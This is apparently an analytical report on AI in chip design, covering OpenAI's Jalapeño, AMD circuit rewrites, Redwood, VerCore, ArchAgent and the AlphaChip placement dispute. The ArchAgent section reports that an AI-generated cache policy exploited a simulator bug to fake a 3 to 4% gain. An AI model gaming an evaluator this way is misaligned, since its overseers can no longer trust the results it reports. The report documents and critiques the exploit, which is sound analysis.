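OpenAI (2026) announced the Jalapeño chip in June 2026, saying that it had gone "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out in just nine months" and that the company believed this was the fastest development cycle ever for a chip of this class. In August, OpenAI credited AI with enabling the team to develop the chip in that time.

The project's length depends on the starting point. ServeTheHome reports that the nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out, and that OpenAI's own timeline puts the architecture concept in late 2024. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. By that count, the team spent about seven months before the first RTL, until February 2025, on hiring, deciding what kind of chip to build and other preparation.

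Tom's Hardware estimates that designing such a chip from scratch usually takes 1.5 to 2 years. Nine months would be at most half that time, but 16 months would be only slightly below the low end of the range. Tom's Hardware doesn't say what starting point it uses, so it isn't clear which of the two figures to compare with its estimate.

Even if Jalapeño was developed unusually quickly, AI is only one of several possible causes. OpenAI's announcement also credits close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, and Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon. Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic from one customer's chip to the next, so parts of Jalapeño may have existed before the project began. The engineers also worked with XLS, a hardware description language that speeds up design. Shan and colleagues mention money, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. To isolate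 the effect of AI, a similar team would have to design a similar chip without it. Nobody has paid for such a comparison, and Krishna and colleagues put the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million.

Work also continued long after tape-out. A revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was in the factory by August 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production at the end of 2027, two years after the first tape-out. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* adds that OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training new models. The chip can help later models indirectly, by making existing ones cheaper to serve and freeing other chips for training, but OpenAI hasn't said how much it expects this to help.

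### AMD's GPUs and CPUs

OpenAI's models have also worked on circuits for AMD, whose GPUs compete with Nvidia's. OpenAI reports improvements in power, performance and area (PPA) of up to 14% on circuit blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, compared with versions that engineers had already optimised heavily. The model rewrote the SystemVerilog and used Synopsys's tools to check that each block behaved as before and to assess the trade-offs between the three measures. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing, and has put others into the files for future versions. On key blocks of its next flagship CPU, AMD verified PPA gains of less than 10%.

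Changing working circuits shortly before manufacture is a considerable risk, so AMD must have been convinced that the rewrites were correct and worthwhile. AMD's case is therefore good evidence that language models can find improvements that expert engineers had missed.

The 14% figure is less informative because it is the best result, perhaps from a single block, and OpenAI gives neither an average nor the separate changes in power, speed and area. The Tom's Hardware headline, *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, presents this as a gain for the whole GPU, which OpenAI did not claim. OpenAI also didn't disclose which models it used, according to the article.

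OpenAI also describes the work as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, which at face value is at least 2.4 times the normal pace (12/5). It doesn't say how it estimated the normal pace. It may have used AMD's past rate of improvement on the same blocks, or an engineer's guess at how long the changes would have taken by hand. OpenAI also doesn't say how many people worked on the project, and a larger team could account for some of the speed.

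The estimate applies to rewriting existing blocks, which is only part of designing a GPU. If this work took a fifth of a project's time, for example, doing it 2.4 times as fast would shorten the project by about 12%.

### A TPU circuit that synthesis also improved

Google reported a similar rewrite in its May 2025 AlphaEvolve white paper. AlphaEvolve edited the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit to remove unneeded bits. For example, a circuit needs only eight wires, one per bit, to carry a number that never exceeds 255. Google's TPU designers confirmed that the edited circuit was correct, and Google included the edit in an upcoming TPU.

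However, Novikov and colleagues add in the white paper that the synthesis tools, which process the RTL later, independently found the same improvement. The finished TPU would probably have been just as small without AlphaEvolve, so the edit is not evidence of a better chip. It does show that a language model can correctly simplify production RTL, and engineers may benefit from having the simpler version earlier.

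This is why one should compare circuits after synthesis, when the tools have already removed what waste they can. OpenAI's 15% saving on the Jalapeño multiplier meets this standard because the company measured it in synthesis.

### Redwood

OpenAI and Google used AI on selected circuits of chips that people designed. The start-up Architect Labs used AI for much more of the work on Redwood, an AI accelerator for small devices such as robots. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company says its AI system then produced and verified the RTL and wrote the firmware in under two weeks.

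Redwood exists only on an FPGA, which runs at 250 MHz according to R&D World. The FPGA version produced 12.1 tokens per second with a small Qwen3 model, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano produced 28, according to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Architect Labs projects that a manufactured version would produce 49 tokens per second at about half the Jetson's power. It compares this projection with the real Jetson when it claims that Redwood is 1.75 times as fast and delivers 3.4 times the performance per watt.

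The projected speed looks like an extrapolation from the clock rate. The Jetson ran at 1,020 MHz, and 12.1 × 1,020/250 = 49.4. If Architect Labs calculated it this way, it assumed that Redwood could reach the Jetson's clock rate and that its speed would grow in proportion. The second assumption is doubtful for decode, because external memory doesn't speed up with the chip's clock. Redwood keeps data close to its arithmetic units, which may help, but testing this would require manufacturing the chip. The analyst Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls Redwood "a prototype and a projection". Nvidia has announced a successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027 that needs 40% less power for the same performance.

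Architect Labs also ran an experiment that it calls an early form of recursive self-improvement. It ran Qwen3 on Redwood and connected the model to its design system, where Qwen3 searched for ways to speed up the operations it was using. The system found several improvements to kernels and circuit timing.

This closes a loop between a model and its hardware, but a faster Redwood, like a faster kernel, wouldn't make Qwen3 a better chip designer. The iXBT article likewise describes the experiment as much narrower than what people usually mean by self-improvement.

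### VerCore

Design Conductor, an agent built by Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor, designed a small processor called VerCore. The agent started from 219 words of requirements and produced a complete layout in 12 hours. Software estimates the layout's clock rate at 1.48 GHz, below the required 1.6 GHz. On a standard processor benchmark, VerCore scored about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011.

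Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody has manufactured VerCore. Its layout follows an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process, so a factory couldn't make the chip without further work.

Design Conductor could work alone for 12 hours because it had an excellent way to check its work. VerCore uses RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions, and a program called Spike simulates exactly what any RISC-V processor should do. The agent ran test programs on both VerCore and Spike and compared the results. When VerCore wrote a wrong value into a register in one test, the agent searched the simulation record and found that, after a jump to another part of the program, the processor was still carrying out instructions it should have discarded. A new kind of AI accelerator has no such reference to test against unless someone writes one first.

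The 219 words also include several important design decisions. They call for a five-stage pipeline, which can work on up to five instructions at once but starts at most one per clock cycle, in order. They also limit the processor to an average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Without this limit, the agent sometimes produced a much worse processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced human architects remain critical.

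Krishna and colleagues nevertheless predict that teams with such agents will finish the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. VerCore is weak evidence for this because it is so small. Its layout measures 70 by 70 micrometres, so about 170,000 copies would fit in the area of Jalapeño's main die. They also report that the agent could fix bugs in the code of a much larger processor, but that is a different task from designing one.

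Some people in the industry objected that the underlying language models might have seen open RISC-V designs in their training data. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) mentions this objection and presents a less familiar design, which the agent worked on for about 80 hours. The design is an accelerator for a method of compressing the data that a language model stores about earlier tokens. Presumably far fewer designs of this sort exist to copy, so this one is a better test of what the agent can do.

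### ArchAgent

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) works at an earlier stage, before any RTL exists. It used AlphaEvolve to invent new cache replacement policies, the rules that decide what to discard when a processor's cache is full. The traditional policy, LRU, discards whatever has gone unused for longest. ArchAgent wrote candidate policies as C++ code for ChampSim, a processor simulator, which measured how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle.

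On SPEC 2006, a set of programs that chip researchers have competed on for years, the best earlier policy, Mockingjay, was 7.0% faster than LRU. After 18 days, ArchAgent found a policy that was 8.0% faster than LRU and 0.9% faster than Mockingjay. On recordings of Google's own workloads, ArchAgent took two days to find a policy that beat the best earlier one by 5.3%.

The Google result is larger mostly because the existing policies it was compared with were weaker. The well-known policies did not suit these workloads. Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than LRU, and the strongest existing policy beat LRU by only 2.9%. Similarly, Meta's gains were largest on the chip for which the fewest experts had written software.

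Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent developed its policies 3 to 5 times as fast as people, based on how long the inventors of earlier policies said their work took. But ArchAgent started from Mockingjay's code, so it benefited from that earlier work. The 18 days also cover only the search, not the time people spent preparing the system and checking its output.

That checking was necessary because one early policy, which seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4%, was exploiting a flaw in ChampSim. When the policy sent data past the cache, the simulator lost the data, so the simulated processor spent no time writing it to memory. The programmers had included a check against this, but the compiler removed it when they optimised the simulator for speed. The researchers also had to judge by hand whether each final policy stayed within the 48-kilobyte storage limit and whether it could be built.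 ChampSim doesn't estimate area or clock rate, and a 1% drop in clock rate from the extra logic would cancel the gain on SPEC.

### Do newer models design better processors?

All these cases show what a model can do at one point in time. Recursive self-improvement also requires later models to do the job better than earlier ones. OpenAI tested for this improvement with PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source RISC-V cores. In one task, a model received the RTL of a core and had to make it faster. In the other, it had to design the core from written requirements and a few templates.

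A design scored zero if it gave wrong outputs in simulation or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. For the others, OpenAI calculated:

throughput = instructions per clock cycle × maximum clock rate

OpenAI measured instructions per cycle on programs the models had not seen, and estimated clock speed with Yosys, an open-source synthesis program. Because the two are multiplied, a loss in one counts against a gain in the other. A core that completes 20% more instructions per cycle but needs a 20% slower clock reaches 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its old throughput. OpenAI then set the best throughput it had observed for each core to 1.0 and averaged the scores of all runs, including those that scored zero.

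The evaluation comprised 9,881 runs with different models, tasks and token budgets. In runs of roughly 112,000 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra did best on average for PicoRV32 and for Ibex, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are direct evidence that OpenAI's newer models are better at designing small processors, at least by this measure.

But the measure is lenient. Few companies would accept a core with twice the area, let alone 16 times, for a moderate increase in speed. The scores also don't show how much faster the new cores were than the originals, because a score of 1.0 stands for the best run.

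All five models scored higher when they designed a core from requirements than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI says the likely reason is that the new designs left out features of the original, such as performance counters and some instructions, that the test programs hardly needed. It says that requiring these features, setting a tighter area limit and checking the timing after layout would make the test more realistic. Both original cores are public, so the models may also have known them from training.

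Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't show that AI-designed chips made the newer models better. OpenAI may have improved the models through more computing power, better data or new training methods, none of which depends on a smaller multiplier.

### Levels of proof and human decisions

A working chip shows that its circuits function at full speed in silicon. A tape-out shows that a company trusted a design enough to pay for manufacturing, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. Testing a design on an FPGA can show that the logic works, but not how fast the finished chip will run or how much power it will use. Simulation is weaker evidence still, because the simulator may be wrong. The table ranks the cases by the strength of their evidence.

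| Case | Furthest stage reported | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | Working engineering samples | The architecture and its goals |
| AMD's GPU | Some changes in a design sent for manufacturing | Which changes to adopt |
| AlphaEvolve's TPU edit | Included in an upcoming TPU | Which circuit to work on, and whether the edit was correct |
| Redwood | Running on an FPGA | The specification |
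| VerCore | Complete layout, tested in simulation | The type of processor, its targets and when to stop |
| ArchAgent | Policy in a simulator, without a circuit | The problem, the starting code and which policies were realistic |

The evidence is strongest where AI did a small part of the work. No chip has been manufactured yet where AI did nearly everything, as in Redwood and VerCore. This is partly because both projects date from 2026, and partly because a company can have an agent design a whole processor in simulation for little money but has much more to lose by manufacturing it.

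*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one small exception, in which a single person directed a group of AI agents and sent a small, formally verified design to a shared manufacturing run within five weeks. A failed chip costs relatively little at that scale.

People also make decisions while an agent is working. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested the processor code, while a person set the goals for each stage, suggested directions such as executing instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. Sagar Karandikar, one of ArchAgent's developers, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that people on his project came up with ideas and guided the language model, which worked out the details of the policies. If agents take over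 more of the detailed work, the time people need for these decisions will increasingly limit the speed of chip projects.

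## AI chip layout tested by outsiders: the AlphaChip dispute

Outsiders can't repeat most of the results companies report for their own chips, because they don't have the designs. AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the large components of a chip, is a partial exception because Google has released much of its code, along with a trained version and one test circuit. Two groups of specialists, one inside Google and one at the University of California, San Diego, compared AlphaChip's layouts with those of older methods, and both found that the older methods usually did better. The researchers who built AlphaChip reject these findings, and Google has used its layouts in several generations of TPUs.

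AlphaChip does macro placement for one block of a chip at a time, such as a memory controller. A block can contain hundreds of macros and a great many small logic cells. AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes choices, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring choices more likely. Unlike AlphaEvolve, it contains no language model.

### How AlphaChip works

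Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, presented the method in the journal *Nature*. For each block, it works like this:

1. The software lays a grid over the block and groups the small cells into clusters, because arranging every cell separately would take too long. In Google's version of Ariane, an open-source processor that both sides use as a test case, 83,000 cells form 799 clusters.
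2. A neural network chooses a grid cell for the first macro, then for the second, until it has placed them all. Ariane has 133.
3. A simple physical model places the clusters, treating the connections between components as springs.
4. The software estimates how good the layout is and adjusts the network accordingly. Then it starts again with an empty grid.

The network has to handle circuits of different sizes, so its designers used a graph neural network, which represents the circuit as a graph with a node for each macro or cluster and an edge for each connection. Each node starts with numbers that describe it, such as its width and height. The network updates each edge's numbers from the two nodes it joins, then each node's numbers from its edges, and repeats this a few times. By then, a macro's numbers also reflect the parts of the circuit it connects to, and the network uses them to give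 each free grid cell a probability.

Because the network gets only one score for a whole layout, it needs many layouts to learn which of its choices were good. Programs called experience collectors produce these layouts in parallel, while GPUs update the network.

AlphaChip can start with an untrained network, but Google first trains it on other blocks, a step called pre-training. For the main results in *Nature*, the researchers used 20 TPU blocks for this step. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, an untrained network took 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in 6. Pre-training took another 48 hours, but a company that lays out many blocks needs to do it only once.

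### The reward and what it leaves out

The score, called the reward, is the negative of an estimated cost:

reward = −(W + λC + γD)

W is the estimated length of the wires, C measures congestion (how many wires pass through the most crowded areas), and D measures how densely components fill the fullest parts of the grid. The weights λ and γ determine how much C and D count. The San Diego group set both weights to 0.5.

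To estimate W, the software draws the smallest rectangle around each set of pins that a wire has to connect, and takes half its perimeter:

length = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

For pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), this gives 3 + 5 = 8. The software adds up the lengths for all the connections and scales the total.

Such an estimate is called a proxy because it stands in for what engineers want to know. They use one because placing every cell and routing every wire can take hours, too long to repeat for each trial layout.

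However, the proxy does not include timing. Suppose layout A has ten wires of 1 millimetre, while layout B has nine of 0.8 millimetres and one of 2.5. B gets the better score for W because it has less wire in total, 9.7 millimetres instead of 10. But if the 2.5-millimetre wire lies on the critical path, B will need a slower clock. The layout with the better score can also use more power, because a wire that switches often uses more energy than an equally long one that rarely does. And a layout can lose points for congestion even if the routing software later finds room for every wire.

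### Simulated annealing

The main rival in this dispute is simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that involves no learning. It begins with a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros or shifting one to a neighbouring grid cell. If a change lowers the cost, the program keeps it. If a change raises the cost by Δ, the program keeps it anyway with probability

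P = exp(−Δ/T)

where T is a number called the temperature, which falls as the search goes on. At a temperature of 0.005, a change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of surviving. At 0.001, the chance is 0.7%.

Early in the search, annealing accepts some bad changes so that it can escape from a layout that no single change can improve. Later it accepts almost only improvements. Annealing can minimise any cost function, including Google's, so researchers can give both methods the same target and see which reaches a lower value. But its results depend a lot on the details, especially the starting layout, the kinds of change it can make and the number of searches run in parallel. A researcher who wants to beat annealing can easily end up comparing a new method with a poor version of it.

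### Google's claims

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They reported results for five TPU blocks and compared AlphaChip with human designers, simulated annealing and RePlAce, a free program from San Diego that moves all the components at once, as if they were electric charges repelling each other.

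Google announced AlphaChip's production use on the day the *Nature* paper appeared, in a note added to Goldie and Mirhoseini's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Goldie and colleagues later reported that 10 AlphaChip layouts went into the TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 into the v5p (September 2021) and 25 into Trillium (October 2022). Google also adopted seven layouts for Axion, its data centre CPU.

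Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) adds that AlphaChip's advantage over Google's layout engineers grew with each of these TPUs. It measures this advantage in average wire length and gives no figures for the finished chips' speed or power. The chip company MediaTek says it has extended the method for its own designs.

The best evidence that AlphaChip outperforms commercial programs and human experts on real TPU blocks is a blind comparison Google ran in May 2020. For each of 20 blocks, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts by final quality, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. The design is sensible because the judges looked at final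 results and didn't know which method had produced each layout. But Goldie and colleagues describe the comparison in a footnote, without the underlying measurements, and say licence agreements prevent them from publishing comparisons with commercial programs.

### A re-test inside Google

A second group of Google researchers, with outside co-authors, tested AlphaChip in *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. They improved Google's simulated annealing by adding two kinds of layout change and a better way to choose the starting layout, then compared it with AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits that chip researchers had used since 2004.

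Igor Markov, one of the co-authors, describes the results in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). With equal computing resources and the same cost function, annealing usually found better layouts than AlphaChip in less time. On the IBM circuits, AlphaChip's wires were about 20% longer than those from the older methods. The group also tried pre-training, using Google's internal code, and found that it made little difference.

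The IBM circuit ibm10 shows a possible reason. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) reports an estimated wire length of 44.1 for AlphaChip and 27.5 for RePlAce, which is 60% more for AlphaChip. This circuit has many macros of different sizes. AlphaChip puts each macro at the centre of a grid cell, which spreads small macros apart, while RePlAce can pack them together.

Google refused to approve the study for publication. Goldie and colleagues say an independent committee at the company found that the experiments didn't support the study's conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing. Outsiders can't settle this for the TPU blocks, since neither the blocks nor the internal code is public. The IBM circuits are public, and the San Diego group later got similar results on them, but those results are weak evidence about performance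 on a modern TPU.

### The first San Diego assessment

Google released code for the method in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. The release left out the simulated annealing program and included two important parts, the cost calculation and the placement of the clusters, only as compiled code, which people can't easily read. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reconstructed these parts and wrote their own annealing program for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023).

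The outside researchers built modern test cases from three open-source designs: the Ariane processor, a larger processor called BlackParrot, and MemPool Group, a cluster of many small processors. They prepared each design for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process and a newer 12-nanometre one. Google's method started from an untrained network and ran with 8 GPUs and 26 experience collectors. Annealing ran as 320 separate searches for 12.5 hours.

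A commercial program from the chip-design software company Cadence gave the best results overall, followed by simulated annealing and then Google's method. A chip designer at IBM also produced better layouts than Google's method, partly by ignoring the grid. Google's method did beat RePlAce, as Goldie and colleagues point out, and RePlAce failed to produce any layout for two of the six cases.

### Google's objections and the updated assessment

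Goldie and colleagues argue that the San Diego group tested a severely weakened version of AlphaChip. They compare leaving out pre-training to testing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, before it had seen a game. The objection is a strong one because AlphaChip's main advertised advantage is that it learns from earlier chips. But the San Diego group had followed Google's public instructions, in which Google said at the time that it could not share the pre-trained model and that training from scratch gave comparable results.

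In September 2024 Google released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025) and changed much of their earlier set-up in response to criticism. A peer-reviewed journal accepted this updated paper in December 2025.

| Objection to the 2023 assessment | Change in the updated assessment | What remains open |
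|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Tests Google's pre-trained network, and one that the group pre-trained on variants of Ariane | Google has not released the blocks used for pre-training |
| 26 experience collectors instead of 512 | 256 collectors | Half of Google's number, so training takes longer |
| 8 GPUs instead of 16 | Still 8, with the same number of examples per update as in *Nature* | Whether 16 would give better layouts |
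| Training stopped too early | Up to 400 rounds instead of 200, with repeat runs when training failed | Whether still longer training would help on the largest circuits |
| Old test circuits | 7-nanometre versions of all three designs, and Google's own Ariane | No TPU blocks |

The update addresses the objection about the number of GPUs less directly than the others. Both sides cite *Scalability and Generalization of Circuit Training for Chip Floorplanning* (2022), by Yue and other Google researchers. The paper recommends 8 GPUs, but 8 was also the largest number tested in the experiment that Goldie and colleagues cite, and results had improved up to that number.

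Google's code repository gives a cost of 0.787 (lower is better) for Ariane, Google's own test circuit. The San Diego group reached 0.772 when training from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained network. These results are the best evidence that the group could run the method properly, at least on this circuit. Simulated annealing reached 0.750, with about 14% less estimated wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip.

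Pre-training also mattered more than the 2023 assessment could show. On BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process, it lowered AlphaChip's placement cost by 8% and shortened the wiring by 31% compared with training from scratch. On the 7-nanometre version, the placement cost fell by 13%. When the group joined four copies of Google's Ariane into one circuit with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, but the pre-trained network produced a usable layout. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that the first assessment had underrated their method, although the improvement was not enough to change the overall result.

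### AlphaChip against the other methods

The updated assessment compares the methods on the three designs in three manufacturing processes, for a total of nine cases. After each method had placed the macros, Cadence's software placed the cells and routed the wires, and the group measured the result. Pre-trained AlphaChip had a higher cost-function value than annealing in six cases and longer wires in seven. Cadence's own placement program produced the shortest wires in eight. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases.

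In the BlackParrot results for the 45-nanometre process, the proxy and the final measurements rank the layouts differently. The timing column adds up how late signals arrive after the clock tick. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire after routing | Power | Total timing violation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 4.82 W | 1,203 ns | 57 hours |
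| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 1,487 ns | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 3,013 ns | 11 hours |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 4.49 W | 868 ns | 19 minutes |
| Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 356 ns | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | 322 ns | Under 12 hours |

Annealing's layout has the lowest proxy cost but by far the worst timing, while the human layout has the highest proxy cost and the best timing. Annealing's better score under Google's cost function therefore mainly shows that it minimises that function well. The comparison with Cadence and the human experts is better evidence of which layout a chip company would want.

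Part of the problem is that wire length contributes only 0.066 to the pre-trained AlphaChip's cost of 0.970, while density and congestion make up the rest. The human experts' layout used much less wire but scored badly on density and congestion. Those poor scores did no harm, since the software routed both layouts without breaking any of the factory's design rules.

Cheng and colleagues also directly measured how well the proxy predicted final results, on 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane that scored well on the proxy. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often two measures agree on the better layout in a pair. The correlation was 0.40 for final wire length, so the proxy ranked about 70% of pairs correctly. For the worst timing violation it was 0.05, or about 53% of pairs, barely better than chance.

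Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar test in the 2023 assessment because it left out layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9. The update still has a cut-off, now at 1.0. Leaving out bad layouts tends to lower a correlation, and the proxy may well be good at telling terrible layouts from decent ones. But a chip designer has to choose among good layouts, and the proxy gives little help in predicting their timing.

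AlphaChip did better than annealing in some respects. It reached a lower cost on MemPool Group, the largest design, in all three processes, perhaps because annealing is slow on large circuits and the researchers limited it to less than 12 hours. AlphaChip also had smaller total timing violations in six of the nine cases according to the paper's summary, or five according to its table.

These timing results are shaky, however, because most come from single runs. In a separate test on Ariane, the group trained Google's method from scratch three times with the same settings and random seed, and got total timing violations of 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds. The wire lengths are more reliable, since they varied by only about 1.5% over nine such runs. Annealing's average wire length was 11% shorter.

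The methods also need very different amounts of computing. If one GPU counts as ten CPUs, as in the *Nature* paper, the pre-trained AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours on BlackParrot, annealing about 900, and Cadence's program fewer than 3. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues cite, AlphaChip's run would cost about $2,100 and annealing's about $36. Both sums are trivial for a company making a chip. The waiting time matters more, because engineers often have to redo a layout when the circuit changes. Google's hardware trained Ariane about 2.6 times as fast as the San Diego machines, but at that ratio a 64-hour run would still take about a day.

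Goldie and colleagues also object to any comparison with commercial software released after their method, because the software's makers might have borrowed from the method. The update therefore includes Cadence versions from before the *Nature* paper. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, the layouts from these older versions used only about 4 to 5% more wire than the newer version's, but about 13% less than the pre-trained AlphaChip's.

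The update's main comparison omits DREAMPlace, a more modern program that Google now recommends for placing the small cells. Cheng and colleagues left it out because they wanted to test the method that *Nature* had published. They ran some tests with it at a reviewer's suggestion, but moved those results to their online repository. The main results are therefore stronger evidence about the published method, with Google's later pre-trained network, than about whatever Google uses now.

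### Markov's review and the *Nature* investigation

In his 2024 article, Markov combined the results of the Google re-test and the first San Diego assessment with his own doubts about the *Nature* paper. He concluded that the paper's method did not improve on existing ones. He also accused the paper of cherry-picking and misreporting, and said the circuits used for training probably overlapped with those used for testing. In *The False Dawn*, he adds that no reinforcement learning method finished in the top five of an open research contest in 2023.

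Goldie and colleagues reply that Markov had co-authored one of the two studies he reviewed and did not say so in the article. This is a serious omission because his argument relies on separate groups having reached the same conclusion, and readers would have judged it differently if they had known he belonged to one of them. The omission does not affect the San Diego group's measurements, which come from that group's own experiments.

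They also deny all the accusations of misconduct. Markov gives little direct evidence that the training and test circuits overlapped, since Google keeps the circuits secret. The same worry applies to the pre-trained network that Google released, but AlphaChip mostly lost in the updated assessment even though any such overlap would have helped it.

*Nature* added an editor's note to the paper in September 2023, warning that others had questioned its performance claims. After an investigation and a second peer review, it removed the note in September 2024 and published an addendum by the researchers. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov objects that the addendum mostly repeats earlier arguments and adds results for only one more secret TPU block. The journal's decision counts against the claim that the paper was fraudulent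 or badly wrong about its own experiments. It isn't evidence on whether AlphaChip beats Cadence's software, because the public tests comparing the two were done elsewhere.

A former Google researcher sued the company in California for wrongful dismissal, alleging fraud in the research. According to a declaration in the court file, quoted by Goldie and colleagues, he told a Google investigator that he had no evidence for his suspicion.

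Nearly everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues say he failed to disclose this, but *The False Dawn* states it. Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego group, helped develop RePlAce, reviewed the *Nature* paper for the journal and supervised Markov's doctorate. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future of Chip Design*.

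This is a good reason to give more weight to results that others can check. The San Diego group has published its code and most of its test data, and other researchers have repeated its annealing runs. The 12-nanometre circuits remain partly secret because the factory owns some of the necessary data. Goldie and colleagues cite a successful replication of the *Nature* results by another team at Google, but as of November 2025 Cheng and colleagues knew of no published replication by outsiders.

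### Why Google might use a method that loses elsewhere

Google's use of AlphaChip is easy to believe. Goldie and colleagues write that winning the TPU team's trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the measurements. A team responsible for such an expensive chip has no reason to accept bad layouts for the sake of a research paper. Markov suggests that Google may be using AlphaChip out of loyalty, on unimportant parts of the chip. That could explain a few blocks, but it seems unlikely to explain 25 layouts in one TPU.

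Both sides could be right for more ordinary reasons. TPU blocks may suit the method better than BlackParrot does, for instance if they contain more empty space or more macros of the same size. Google can also pre-train on earlier versions of almost the same block, which Yue and colleagues found more useful than training on a varied collection. A layout team can run several methods and keep the best result for each block, so a tool that produces the best layout for a third of the blocks would be worth having even if another tool is better on average.

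So we can't tell from production use what would have happened without AlphaChip. Google compares AlphaChip's layouts with those of its own engineers, and the blind test against commercial programs dates from 2020. If Cadence's program can now lay out a TPU block equally well in 20 minutes, AlphaChip adds almost nothing to the chip beyond what Google could have bought.

A fairer test is now possible. The updated assessment comes with public 7-nanometre versions of BlackParrot, MemPool Group and Google's Ariane. Google could run its internal version of AlphaChip on these designs and publish the layouts for others to measure. It could also release one block from an older TPU. The v5e, for example, taped out in 2020, and its layout probably reveals little that still matters to competitors.

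### From a better layout to faster AI research

Even if AlphaChip won such a test, the result would not show how much it speeds up AI development. Google DeepMind says AlphaChip takes hours where people need weeks or months. The human experts in the San Diego tests needed less than 12 hours per design, so the longer figure probably includes waiting for other steps and redoing the layout as the circuit changes. A faster placement program removes only some of that time.

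Suppose AlphaChip shortens a two-year chip design project by a month. That cuts the design time, which excludes manufacturing, by about 4%. Google would then have the new TPU a month earlier, which could make its training runs somewhat cheaper for that month. Shorter wires might also save some power while the chip is in use, but Google has not published a comparison of a whole TPU's power use with and without AlphaChip's layouts.

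Any self-improvement here would be limited to macro placement, one step in a long design process. AlphaChip gets better at this step with practice, since each new chip gives it more blocks to train on, but on the public test circuits it hasn't yet caught up with software that Cadence was selling in 2019. Google trains Gemini on TPUs with AlphaChip layouts, but Gemini doesn't place the macros on the next TPU, so a more capable Gemini doesn't make AlphaChip any better.

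## Benchmark tests of AI-written GPU code, and speedups that proved false

Anyone can test AI on GPU kernels without access to a company's secret designs, by giving several models the same operation to speed up, running the results on the same chip and comparing the times. Since early 2025, researchers have built more than a dozen benchmarks that work this way. In some, AI-written kernels run four times as fast as the baseline, while in others they run slower than ordinary PyTorch. A few of the largest reported speedups turned out to be errors.

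### How a kernel benchmark works

Each task comes with a short PyTorch program, called the reference, that defines what the kernel has to compute. The model writes a kernel to replace the reference, and the evaluator runs both programs on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. The outputs rarely match exactly because of rounding, so the evaluator accepts differences up to a limit called the tolerance. If the kernel passes, the evaluator times it.

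A kernel may finish in a fraction of a millisecond, so small disturbances can distort the timing. Nvidia's benchmark, described in *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), runs each kernel 10 times as a warm-up and then 50 times for measurement, and repeats this three times. Before every timed run, it clears the chip's cache, which might otherwise still hold data from the previous run. It also fixes the chip's clock rate.

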